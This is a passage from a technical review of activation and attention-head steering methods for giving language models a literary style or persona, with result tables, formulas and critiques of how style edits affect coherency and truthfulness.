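Izawa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score each answer from 0 to 100 for the persona and for coherency. Text that isn't valid English gets 0 for coherency, and an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question gets 100. When three people judged which of two answers was more coherent, they agreed with the model 91.7% of the time, but the pairs were easy to judge because one answer had scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30.

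The table shows how steering Qwen's residual stream towards humour affected one answer about recycling. The system prompt had already asked for jokes.

| Edit strength | Humour | Coherency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

At a strength of 2, the answer was mostly repetitions of "like". Other personas stayed coherent at higher strengths. A passionate appeal to save a bookshop still scored above 85 for coherency at a strength of 1.5. Across all six personas, coherency fell faster when steering added a trait than when it removed one.

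Standard benchmarks did not detect much of this. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. In Qwen, perplexity rose by similar amounts whether steering added or removed a trait, so it did not reflect the difference in coherency between the two. Perplexity tracked coherency more closely in Llama. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell modestly, but only after coherency had collapsed.

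MMLU probably doesn't detect the problem because the model only has to choose an option, not write a long answer. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so perplexity can also fail to detect the problem, and DRESS's fluency score could be good despite a similar collapse. The GPT-4 ratings are a better check, and DRESS's high ratings suggest that its text did not collapse at the chosen strength.

### Comparing five editing sites

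Izawa and colleagues then compared edits at five sites: the residual stream after the MLP, the residual stream after attention, the whole attention output, the three selected heads, and those three heads plus others whose contributions point the opposite way. At each site, they varied the edit's strength and plotted persona against coherency.

They reduced each curve to one number by averaging the best persona score available at or above each coherency level, from 80 up to the highest level that all five sites could reach. Suppose that highest level is 95, and one setting gives a persona score of 60 with a coherency of 85 while another gives 30 with 95. The best available score is 60 between levels 80 and 85 and 30 between 85 and 95, so the average is 40.

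These are the results for two of the conditions:

| Editing site | Adding humour, Qwen | Adding hallucination, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 26.4 |
| Stream after attention | 29.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| Three selected heads | 60.7 | 38.5 |
| Selected and opposing heads | 41.1 | 25.9 |

Six personas and two tasks, adding a trait and removing one, gave 12 conditions per model. Editing only the selected heads performed best in 11 of them on Qwen and 9 on Llama. Scoring the curves by their lower envelope instead gives 11 and 10. Including the opposing heads usually made results worse. The toy layer helps explain why, since steering heads 1 and 3 together adds a multiple of $(3, 0)$, which is less than head 1 adds alone.

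The selected heads did especially well at removing traits, but writing in a new style means adding one. On Llama, they won only three of the six conditions that added a trait. They won with humorous, passionate and "loser", which are closer to a manner of writing than the other traits are. They lost with evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which were their only losses on Llama.

The choice of layer may also have favoured the heads. For each model and persona, Izawa and colleagues list one steering layer, the layer where editing the attention output had worked best. For Llama this was always layer 14, although an earlier search had recommended layer 16 for edits to the residual stream.

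When steering added a trait, editing the residual stream preserved MMLU and IFEval scores better than editing the heads did. According to the main text, this happened occasionally and only for the harmful personas, but according to the appendix, it was the general pattern. Either way, Izawa and colleagues overstate the result in their summary for the ICML conference, which describes the method as "perfectly preserving" the model's ability to write clearly and logically.

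### What a head contains and what it adds

Probe accuracy depends on how far apart the two classes are compared with the spread within each class, while the contribution score depends on the size of the difference. Suppose switching to the target style shifts head A's output by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01 within each style, and head B's output by 5, with a standard deviation of 5. If the outputs follow bell curves, a probe classifies almost every answer correctly from head A and only about 69% from head B, so ITI's ranking would choose head A. But if the output matrix passes both shifts on equally, in the direction of the layer's persona vector, head B's contribution score is 50 times as high.

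Style could therefore be readable from heads in every layer even if only a few heads contribute much to it. DRESS's scores stay fairly stable as the number of edited heads changes, which is compatible with this, since a few of its 64 heads could be producing most of the style change.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a more detailed explanation of why some readable directions have little effect. They approximate the effect of a small edit $v$ on a concept as the product of three factors:

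$$\underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \times \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \times \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,\, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and $J$ converts a small change in activation into changes in the tokens' scores. The vector $r$ has a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for the others. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its probability. Capacity is low if the later layers barely respond to the edit. Responsiveness is low if the concept's tokens are very unlikely or already almost certain. Alignment is low if the edit promotes other tokens instead.

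Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts on four models and found that low capacity reduced an edit's effect by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. The difference of means had 26.4% more capacity than probe directions. When they restricted probes to directions with high capacity, the probes steered 17% to 118% better, depending on the model, and detected concepts only 3% less accurately. These results support the distinction between detection and control, but they don't show which heads control Shakespearean English, because Shafran and Geva edited whole layers and did not study literary style.

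Their results on responsiveness also suggest a limit on which words style edits can introduce. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already in the model's top 2.5%. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is 3,200 tokens, which could easily include "thou" where "you" would fit but might not include a rarer archaic word.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* found no consistent benefit from choosing heads by how well they separated two classes, but this may be weak evidence that such probe-like rankings are no better than chance. The paper also found that neither a steering direction nor its opposite consistently worked better. If the direction itself had no reliable effect, choosing better heads could hardly have helped.

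### Better detectors

Improving the detector can improve the choice of heads, even without measuring what each head adds to the stream. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, replace ITI's linear probes with a non-linear method:

1. For each head, train a small neural network that compresses the output into eight pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest of 32 learned vectors. Each output becomes a sequence of eight code numbers. The training also encourages answers of the same class to have similar codes.
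2. Fit one sequence model to the codes for truthful answers and another to the codes for untruthful ones. Score a new answer by $\log p_{+} - \log p_{-}$, the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give its codes.
3. Rank the heads by how often a truthful answer scores higher than an untruthful one, and edit the higher-ranked heads more strongly.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, REAL's top 48 heads overlapped very little with ITI's. REAL's largest reported improvement over ITI, a relative gain of 81.5%, came from this model on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. But ITI lowered the unedited model's score from 40.2% to 24.5%, while REAL raised it to 44.4%, an improvement of about four percentage points over no editing.

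A more useful comparison varies the number of edited heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which scored 28.5% without edits. The table shows results for the version of REAL that edits every chosen head at the same strength.

| Heads edited | ITI (%) | REAL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.3 | 30.9 |
| 5 | 30.7 | 37.1 |
| 10 | 31.4 | 37.6 |
| 100 | 25.2 | 29.1 |
| All 1,024 | 17.8 | 17.8 |

The two methods score the same when they edit every head, because no selection is involved. REAL's advantage with fewer heads therefore seems to come from choosing better ones. It scored slightly higher with five heads than with 48 (36.9%), so a few well-chosen heads can be enough for this task.

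Zhan and colleagues did not test literary style. If hundreds of heads can separate Shakespearean from plain answers perfectly, a more sensitive detector would still leave them tied. Their detector is also slower than computing contribution scores, which requires only averages and some matrix arithmetic. At about 50 seconds per head, processing the 1,600 heads in DRESS's main model one at a time would take roughly 22 hours.

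### Preference heads

Another approach is to remove each head and see whether the model becomes worse at predicting text in the target style. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, do this for individual users. A head's preference contribution score is the average increase in prediction error on text the user wrote when the head's output is missing:

$$\mathrm{PCS}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{without } i} - L\right].$$

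They call the highest-scoring heads preference heads. Instead of adding a steering vector, they run the model with and without these heads at every token and exaggerate the difference:

$$\tilde\ell = (1+\gamma)\,\ell_{\text{with}} - \gamma\,\ell_{\text{without}},$$

where $\ell$ holds the scores the model gives to possible next tokens and $\gamma$ sets the strength. If a word scores 3 with the heads and 2 without them, $\gamma = 1$ raises its score to 4.

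Each user had only a few high-scoring heads, and different users shared almost none of them. Izawa and colleagues, by contrast, found that largely the same heads served several personas. Each writer's style might depend on a different small set of heads. But rankings from a small amount of text are noisy, and noise would also reduce the overlap. Comparing rankings from two halves of the same user's text would show how much of the difference between users is due to noise.

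The benefits for generated text were mixed. On Llama-3-8B, the method scored highest of four for personalised news headlines, with a word-overlap score of 0.179 against 0.177 for the next best. For scholarly titles, it came last on all three models tested. People judging 100 headlines preferred it in 40% of cases and a rival method in 34%, a gap that chance could easily produce. Replacing the chosen heads with random ones consistently made results worse, so the selection seems to matter. But a user's text reflects favourite topics as well as style, and this score can't be used to separate the two.

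### Larger models and literary registers

The three-head pattern weakened in the larger models that Izawa and colleagues tested. In Gemma-3-12B, steering the attention output strengthened personas at layers 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the effective layers were 27, 32 and 39, and the best one depended on the trait. Both models still had individual heads with strong effects, but in Qwen the contribution score did not fully predict which ones.

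They suggest that larger models have room to spread the function over more layers. But the larger models also differ in design from the two smaller ones, so size may not be the cause. DRESS's main model has 14 billion parameters and 40 layers, so it is risky to assume that three heads in one layer would be enough there.

Personas and registers also require different changes to a model's writing. A model can sound passionate by choosing encouraging content and adding exclamation marks, but to sound Shakespearean without changing the content, it has to adjust pronouns, verb endings, word order and vocabulary throughout the answer. These adjustments may depend on different heads. Ma and colleagues could test this with their existing contrast pairs by computing contribution scores in every layer, steering only the highest-scoring heads, and comparing the results with those from the 64 heads their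 probes selected.

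## Does changing the style change what the model says is true?

A style edit can make an answer less accurate even when most of its meaning survives. Semantic preservation scores compare the steered answer with the unedited one, not with the facts, so they can miss a single changed word that makes a true sentence false. Shen and colleagues therefore measured how often answers to questions in Chinese were both true and informative. The rate was 68.1% for the unedited model and 30.6% when DRESS steered it towards the style of *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Their own method, StyliTruth, which adds a second edit for truthfulness, reached 50.0%. They attribute the drop to attention heads that carry both style and truth, but they have much weaker evidence for this cause than for the drop itself.

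### What the wrong answers look like

Their opening example is the question "Which birds can add up numbers just as well as humans?" They present the start of a steered reply as a falsehood. It reads "N neth erst been documented that fowls" can add as well as man. The complete reply, which comes from DRESS, adds that parrots, magpies and canaries have some skill with numbers but lack man's precision, which is roughly right. "N neth" looks like a garbled "never", so the edit may have damaged the spelling of a negation without changing the model's answer.

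A clearer error occurs on a question about which country has the most Nobel laureates. The answer was the United States with StyliTruth but Sweden with ITI and DRESS. The DRESS answer credited Sweden with 24 laureates in fields "including both the quacks and the sciences". These examples don't include the unedited model's answers, so the style edit may not have caused the mistake. StyliTruth makes mistakes too. One of its showcase answers repeats the modern myth that scholars in the Middle Ages "generally believed that the Earth was flat".

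Many of the Chinese answers are useless rather than false. When asked what the Emancipation Proclamation did, the model steered with ITI described a couple looking at each other and exclaiming "Good! Good! Good!", and the model steered with DRESS replied that this was a long story. When asked whether Apple computers get viruses, the ITI model answered "Who cares?" and the DRESS model suggested going online first and worrying later. These answers could be lines of dialogue from the novel. A judge looking for correct answers would mark them down, even though they make no false claims about either topic.

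### Heads that carry both style and truth

For each head, Shen and colleagues compute the mean difference between stylised and ordinary answers, $\bar\delta_s$, and between true and false ones, $\bar\delta_t$. They measure the overlap between the two vectors by their absolute cosine similarity. The overlap was 0.64 standard deviations higher in heads whose probes ranked near the top for both properties than in the other heads (p = 0.01). The August 2025 version of their paper mistakenly gave a p-value of 0.0011 for the same t statistic, 2.71, which cannot give a two-sided p-value below about 0.007.

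The difference may partly reflect how well we can measure the directions. If a head barely responds to style or truth, its mean differences will be mostly unrelated variation, and two unrelated vectors in 128 dimensions are nearly at right angles. Heads that respond strongly to both have clearer directions, so any overlap is easier to see.

The truth direction may also contain some style. Shen and colleagues assume that their true and false answers differ only in truth, but true answers to trick questions are often more cautious. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes trained to separate true from false statements find directions that only partly reflect truth and also reflect spurious correlations. These probes also confidently misclassify statements that are neither true nor false. If the truth direction includes a cautious tone, it could overlap with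 a literary style for reasons that have little to do with facts.

Shen and colleagues also compare the style direction at one head with the truth direction at another, and find cosines near zero. They conclude that edits at different heads won't interfere, but the comparison cannot establish this. Each head has its own coordinates, and rotating them changes nothing in the model as long as the output matrix rotates to match. The cosine between vectors from two heads depends on those arbitrary coordinates. What matters is the overlap after each head's slice of the output matrix has converted its vector for the residual stream:

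$$\langle W_i\bar\delta_{s,i},\; W_j\bar\delta_{t,j}\rangle.$$

This could be large even when the original cosine is zero.

### Separating the two edits

StyliTruth uses probes to choose one set of heads for style and another for truth. At each head it applies SVD to the differences between paired answers and keeps the top $K$ directions, as DRESS does. A head in only one of the sets gets only that edit. A head in both gets two edits, and there StyliTruth first removes the style directions from the truth differences. If $D_t$ holds those differences as rows and $P_s$ projects onto the style subspace, it computes

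$$\tilde D_t = D_t(I - P_s)$$

and applies SVD to $\tilde D_t$. The resulting truth directions are all at right angles to the style directions.

Suppose the style direction at a shared head is $(1, 0)$ and the truth direction is $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Adding the style direction then moves the head's output by 0.6 towards falsehood. Adding 0.6 times the truth direction would cancel this, but the total edit would be $(0.64, 0.48)$, which reduces the style component by over a third. StyliTruth removes the first component of the truth direction, which is the part along the style direction, leaving $(0, 1)$ after rescaling. Adding 0.75 times this new direction gives a total edit of $(1, 0.75)$, which keeps the full style component and has no net effect along the original truth direction.

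In this example, the style edit hasn't changed, so it still pushes the model towards false answers. The separation stops the truth edit from weakening the style, but the truth edit must still be strong enough to offset that push. Shen and colleagues plot stylised and ordinary answers in the separated truth subspace and show that they largely overlap. They overlap because constructing this subspace removes the main directions along which those answers differ.

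### The strength at each token

At each token, StyliTruth compares the head's output $o$ with $\mu^{+}$, the average output over the target answers. Along a direction $v_i$ with singular value $s_i$, it adds

$$\frac{\lambda s_i}{d}\,\langle \mu^{+} - o,\; v_i\rangle\, v_i,$$

where $d$ is the length of the head output and $\lambda$ the edit strength, set separately for style and truth. If $\lambda = 1$, $s_i = 64$, $d = 128$ and the gap along $v_i$ is 4, the edit is $2v_i$. Because $v_i$ appears twice in the formula, its sign makes no difference, unlike in DRESS.

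The formula has another practical advantage. Let $M = \frac{\lambda}{d}\sum_i s_i v_i v_i^{\top}$. The edited output is then

$$o + M(\mu^{+} - o) = (I - M)\,o + M\mu^{+},$$

a fixed matrix times $o$ plus a fixed vector. A researcher could merge both into the model's weights by replacing the head's slice $W_i$ with $W_i(I - M)$ and storing $W_i M\mu^{+}$ as a bias. The same works for the truth edit. DRESS's non-linear token-level factor rules this out. The merged edit would also act on the user's question, not only on the answer.

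### Results on TruthfulQA

Shen and colleagues tested the methods on TruthfulQA and a Chinese translation of it, using the main model from the DRESS experiments. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. All figures are percentages.

| Style | Method | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Unedited | – | – | 68.1 |
| Chinese | ITI | 11.1 | 15.3 | 9.7 |
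| Chinese | DRESS | 34.7 | 40.3 | 30.6 |
| Chinese | StyliTruth | 51.4 | 77.8 | 50.0 |
| Shakespeare | ITI | 22.2 | 25.0 | 19.4 |
| Shakespeare | DRESS | 34.7 | 38.9 | 33.3 |
| Shakespeare | StyliTruth | 41.7 | 43.1 | 38.9 |

In Chinese, StyliTruth recovers about half of what DRESS loses. Its largest gain is in informativeness, which fits the evasive answers quoted above. But slightly fewer of its answers pass the style classifier, 91.3% compared with 98.8% for DRESS.

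The unedited model's score appears only in the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference, in a table that varies the number of directions, where zero means no edit. Neither version gives an unedited score for English, so we don't know how much the Shakespearean edit lowered the score, if at all. The unedited model may also have done badly on the English questions.

Comparing the two languages is risky because GPT-4o, the judge, received different instructions for each. In Chinese, it had to decide whether an answer was correct "to some extent" and helpful in any respect. In English, it had to decide simply whether the answer was correct and whether it was helpful. In both languages it received the question and the answer but no reference answer, so it had to rely on its own knowledge.

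The samples are also small. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/72, which suggests 72 test questions per language. StyliTruth would then lead DRESS by 14 answers in Chinese and only 4 in English, so the English gap could easily be chance.

The ICLR version adds results from three more models, which make it less likely that the overall pattern is due to chance. The table shows the percentage of answers that were both true and informative.

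| Model | Chinese: DRESS | Chinese: StyliTruth | Shakespeare: DRESS | Shakespeare: StyliTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 37.5 | 47.2 | 23.6 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.8 | 51.4 | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.3 | 41.7 | 20.8 | 32.5 |

StyliTruth leads in every comparison, but the comparisons are not independent tests if each model answered the same questions. The tables also appear to contain at least one copying error, since all eight scores for contrastive activation addition in the Chinese style are identical for Qwen2-7B and the 14-billion-parameter model.

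The ITI scores are harder to interpret because it is unclear which method produced them. In their list of baselines, Shen and colleagues describe ITI as a "reference-free, bidirectional preference objective". That phrase matches a different method, Reference-free Preference Steering, which Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* to promote or suppress concepts. Shen and colleagues describe ITI correctly elsewhere in the paper, so this may be a slip in the text. Even if the scores do come from ITI, a low truthfulness score here would not contradict the gains in Li and colleagues' original experiments, because in this test the method was used to steer towards style.

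### Does the separation help?

StyliTruth has an advantage over DRESS because it learns from true and false answers as well as stylised ones. Shen and colleagues made its 2,312 truth pairs from TruthfulQA, the benchmark they also use for testing. If any of these pairs came from test questions, the score would be too high. Comparing StyliTruth with DRESS also can't show how much of the benefit comes from the truth edit itself and how much comes from making it orthogonal to style.

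Their ablations in the Chinese style come closer. OA is the overall style score, multiplied by 100.

| Version | OA | True and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Style edit alone | 12.3 | 33.1 |
| Both edits, not separated | 11.0 | 31.9 |
| Both edits, separated | 15.5 | 50.0 |

Adding a truth edit without separating it from style did not help, and neither did running the edits one after the other. When a second pass steered the stylised answer towards truth, OA fell to 1.6 and the truth score rose only to 34.7%. These results favour separating truth from style, provided the edit strengths suited each version equally well.

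Removing the token-level adjustment also lowered the truth score, probably to about 29.2%, or 21 answers out of 72. The table lists 20.2%, but this is probably a misprint, because the table also gives 0.1575 as the harmonic mean of OA and the truth score, which requires the higher figure.

The experiment that varies $K$ suggests that a simpler method, leaving truth edits out of the heads that also carry the style edit, might achieve about half the gain. With $K = 128$, the style subspace fills a head's whole output space. Removing it leaves no truth directions at the shared heads, so StyliTruth can edit for truth only at the other heads. It still scored 41.7%, compared with 31.9% when the edits overlap. This isn't a clean comparison, because raising $K$ also changes the style edit.

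The ablations also don't show that shared heads caused the original loss of accuracy. To test this directly, one could apply the style edit only at heads outside the truth set, then only at an equal number of shared heads, adjusting the strengths so that both edits change the style by the same amount. If Shen and colleagues are right, the first edit should reduce accuracy much less.

### How much truth information is lost

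Removing the style directions discards part of the truth differences. Shen and colleagues measure the loss as

$$\frac{\lVert D_t P_s\rVert^2}{\lVert D_t\rVert^2},$$

the share of the differences' total squared length that lies in the style subspace. They argue that it is about $K/d$, which they call negligible because $K$ is much smaller than $d$.

The estimate holds if the truth differences have no particular relation to the style subspace. But StyliTruth removes directions only at the shared heads, where Shen and colleagues report that style and truth are entangled. With a single style direction in 128 dimensions, the estimated loss $K/d$ would be 0.8%, but the actual loss would be 36% if every truth difference had a cosine of 0.6 with that direction.

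Even the optimistic estimate of the loss is not small at the settings they use. It is 12.5% with $K = 16$, as in DRESS, and 50% with $K = 64$, which gave their best results. They could have calculated the actual loss from the head outputs they had already recorded, without assuming anything about overlap.

Losing much of the truth signal is not necessarily harmful, since the aim is to remove the part that interferes with style. The truth score stays between 48.6% and 50.0% for $K$ from 16 to 96. Still, at $K = 64$ the method divides the head's output space in half rather than isolating a few style directions.

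### Other reasons for losing accuracy

Unfamiliar wording could make a model less accurate even if no head carried both style and truth. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests whether a model's internal distinction between true and false statements survives rewording that preserves their meaning. It compares three detection methods on four model families and concludes that the distinction depends on superficial resemblance to training text. A model steered to answer in mock-Elizabethan English has to continue from its own unusual wording, so it may recall the relevant fact less reliably.

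Some steering methods stay accurate because they hardly change the text. In the Chinese test, the LM-Steer baseline scored 59.7% for truth and informativeness, the closest to the unedited model, but only 7.5% of its answers were in the target style. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that its personality steering preserved or slightly improved scores on TruthfulQA and MMLU. The method predicts a steering strength for each input, and the strengths it predicted on MMLU were near zero. Weak steering is sensible when a question needs no personality, but it would not help a user who wants a factual answer in Shakespearean English.

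### Do old words bring old beliefs?

Texts written in Elizabethan English tend to contain Elizabethan ideas, so a vector derived from them could encode both the style and the ideas. DRESS's question about lungs "stopp'd with phlegm" may be an example.

Some uses call for the old ideas. In the *Chronologic* benchmark (2026), models must answer as, for example, an American fashion writer in the 1870s, and the answer has to suit the writer's social perspective as well as the period's style. A style edit, by contrast, should keep the modern answer and change only its wording.

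An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, tried to separate style from what the model says is true. They made models respond as people from three past eras, which they call Old, Middle and Early Modern. Early Modern covers 1500 to 1700 in English and the thirteenth to the early twentieth century in Chinese, so it includes both styles in the DRESS benchmarks.

For each era, they prompted a model to adopt a persona from the period and perform 15 tasks, such as explaining how to treat a fever. They averaged the activations and subtracted the average for a modern persona. For some versions of the resulting "time" vector, they also used real historical texts, and for some they fit a smooth curve through the eras. They added the vector to the residual stream, not to individual heads, and scaled it to between 5% and 15% of the stream vector's length.

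The full vector changes content as well as style. When asked how to live a good life, the unsteered model began by saying that philosophers had debated the question for thousands of years. With the Early Modern English vector, it advised "know thyselfe first, then seeke vertue", and with the Old Chinese vector, it recommended filial piety and reverence. Adding the Old English vector during a response to a modern Chinese prompt even changed the language of the output to Old English.

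### Subtracting the style

To remove the style, An and colleagues collected sentences that express roughly the same idea in the wording of different eras. "Time waits for no one", for example, becomes "Time and Tide wait for no Man, but ever flow onward". They used PCA on the differences in activations to find a style subspace, then subtracted the time vector's projection onto it:

$$v_{\text{rest}} = v_{\text{time}} - P_{\text{style}}\,v_{\text{time}}.$$

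If $v_{\text{time}} = (3, 4)$ and the style direction is $(1, 0)$, the remainder is $(0, 4)$.

They then steered the model with each vector and found the dates of the people, inventions and other entities it mentioned. The table gives the shares that were and were not too recent for the target era, averaged over the three eras. It covers the version of the method that combines historical texts with the smooth curve.

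| Model | Too recent: full vector | Too recent: style removed | In period: full vector | In period: style removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19.3% | 16.9% | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 38.4% | 34.5% | 59.9% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.3% | 21.6% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 27.6% | 35.9% | 69.1% | 64.0% |

For most of the models, removing the style subspace made little difference. An and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode information about the period that doesn't depend on archaic wording. For the Old era, however, removing style noticeably increased the share of entities that were too recent. Anachronisms also increased for Gemma with all four versions of the method, and in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and version across all four models. Most of these changes are small compared with the variation between answers, whose standard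 deviation is usually around 20 percentage points.

Several features of the experiment may make persistence look stronger than it is. The steering formula rescales every vector to the same relative length. In the example, $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$ while the remainder becomes $(0, 1)$, so removing style strengthens the rest of the edit by a quarter. This could explain why one of the models improved. The subtraction may also leave some style behind, particularly if the PCA subtracts the mean difference first. Finally, the sentence pairs don't match perfectly in meaning. The Early Modern version of "The flowers are blooming" adds a "sweet perfume", so the style subspace probably includes some content.

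Every entity is by definition either too recent or in period, so the two shares should add up to 100%, but they add up to only 85.8% for Llama with the full vector. This may be because answers that mention no entities count as zero on both measures. The tables also lack results for an unsteered model judged by the standards of the past eras, which would show how much the vectors contribute.

Even taken at face value, the experiment tests only whether a sense of period survives without the style. For DRESS, the question is instead whether the style alone brings period beliefs with it. An and colleagues could test this by steering with only the part they subtracted, $P_{\text{style}}\,v_{\text{time}}$, and asking factual questions that people of the era got wrong, such as what causes disease.

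If the model's beliefs did change, a truth edit like StyliTruth's might not prevent it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe to separate true from false statements and another to separate falsehoods people believed in a past era from falsehoods they did not. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles. An edit could therefore make the model favour an era's mistaken beliefs while barely changing its activations along the general truth direction. However, the truth probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds.

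## When do prompts, fine-tuning or edits elsewhere work better?

Head steering is practical for someone who runs an open model, has or can make contrast pairs, and wants many answers in one style. Someone who can only use a model through a text interface has to use a prompt or, if the provider offers it, fine-tuning. When all the options are available, none is always best. In the most closely matched comparison, steering one layer of a small open model imitated a translator about as well as a prompt with 20 examples, and it ran faster.

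### What each approach needs

Head steering requires recording head outputs and changing them while the model writes, and an interface that only takes in and returns text allows neither. A vector taken from an open model would not help, because each model's heads have their own coordinates. Some interfaces also return next-token probabilities, but the model computes these after its last layer, too late for an edit to a head. The provider could run the edit itself, which for a constant vector would only require storing a bias.

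Users can sometimes fine-tune a model without access to its weights, because some companies will train a private copy on a customer's examples. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) used such a service to imitate living authors. Of the three leading models in its prompting experiment, only GPT-4o could be fine-tuned this way.

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | text interface | weights or a provider's service | weights and code that edits activations |
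| Sample texts | none to a few dozen | hundreds to tens of thousands | about 20 to several thousand |
| Training | none | yes | often only averages or probes |
| Context length | examples take up space in every request | no examples needed | no examples needed |
| Extra cost per answer | grows with the examples | little or none | little for a constant vector |

### How well do newer models imitate from a prompt?

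DRESS beat few-shot prompting on two models from early 2024, but newer models are much better at period style. In 2025, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* found that examples of period prose in a prompt did not make a model write consistently in that style. But by September 2026, *Chronologic* reported that when GPT-6 was told to write as if in 1884, an automated judge usually dated the result to within four years of the target. GPT-6 still exaggerated the features of old prose that differ most from modern norms. DRESS has a similar fault, as its answers often open with "Verily".

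Imitating an ordinary person is harder. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* tested six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model received writing by one of 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen for their consistent style, and wrote a new text in that reviewer's style. The researchers compared texts using an embedding model trained to recognise authors. On average, two reviews were 0.20 apart if the same person wrote them and 0.37 apart if different people did, and 0.26 was the best cut-off for distinguishing the two cases.

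Most of the models struggled to get close enough to their targets. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it reused sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors reuse their own. A steering vector has an advantage over examples in a prompt because it contains no sentences to copy. The test is a poor guide to how well models imitate Shakespeare, though, because their training data includes his plays and a great deal of writing about them.

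Adding more examples to a prompt may not help. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested imitation of individual authors with up to 20 excerpts, and performance peaked at five. None of these studies compares a prompt with head steering on the same model, so they don't show whether DRESS would still have an advantage on a newer model.

### Steering towards a translator's style

*Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (Scalena, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) directly compares prompting with steering. The study used seven novels, including *Dream of the Red Chamber* and *Pinocchio*, each with two published English translations. The model had to translate new paragraphs in the style of one of the two translators. In *Dream of the Red Chamber*, for example, one translator has a Taoist say "Very good, I will go with you then", while the other has him say he is "ready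 to follow you, whenever you please to go".

Their main method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

1. Run the model on 20 paragraphs with the chosen translator's version, then with the model's own default translation. Record the activations at one layer and convert them into features.
2. For each feature, compute the mutual information between its value and the label "translator" or "machine". This measures how much knowing the value reveals about the label. Keep 40 of the most informative features.
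3. While the model translates, move those features towards their average values for the translator, multiplied by an edit strength.

The table gives results averaged over all novels and translators. "Target style" is the average probability that a trained classifier gives to the chosen translator. Quality is the score from COMET, which automatically compares a translation with a reference, here the chosen translator's version.

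| Method | Gemma 2 9B: target style | Quality | Tokens per second | Llama 3.1 8B: target style | Quality | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.08 | 0.71 | 25.7 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 25.9 |
| Written description of the style | 0.22 | 0.72 | 24.6 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 25.5 |
| Prompt with 20 examples | 0.31 | 0.73 | 16.8 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 17.2 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.70 | 25.3 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 24.2 |
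| Trained activation edit (ReFT) | 0.34 | 0.67 | 25.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 24.7 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.33 | 0.72 | 25.1 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 23.1 |

Autoencoder steering matches the 20-example prompt on style and nearly matches it on quality. On Llama, the simple difference of means scores higher than both on style but slightly lower on quality. Even the best method gives the intended translator a probability of only 0.38.

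Steering's clearest advantage over putting examples in the prompt is speed. At the measured rates, Gemma would take about 12 seconds to write 300 tokens with steering and 18 seconds with the examples in its prompt. When Scalena and colleagues used more examples for the Russian novel, steering kept improving without slowing generation. Prompting became slower and eventually exceeded the model's context length or the available memory. Models with longer contexts would reach that limit later but would still have to process the examples.

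Prompting and steering also seem to affect the model in similar ways. The researchers trained a probe on activations from prompted runs to predict whether the output would read as human or machine translation, then applied it to steered activations. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe's average probability for "human" was 0.93 when steering had changed the classifier's label from machine to human, and 0.12 when the label had stayed at machine.

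Training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so the method suits models for which someone has already published one. For Llama, Scalena and colleagues used an autoencoder that was available for only one layer, which may not be the best layer for style. The edit strength also has to be chosen carefully. At strengths of up to 150, the classifier rated the text in some languages as almost certainly human, although it was mostly nonsense.

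### Editing individual neurons

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron Activation Modulation for Text Style Transfer*, edit the last layer one number at a time. Their method, NAM-TST, rewrites a given sentence, so it also receives the content in the prompt. It needs 500 sentence pairs. For each neuron $k$, the researchers compute the difference in activation between the two styles, $\Delta a_k$, and a gradient $G_k$, and rank the neurons by

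$$\mathrm{ASI}_k = |\Delta a_k\, G_k|.$$

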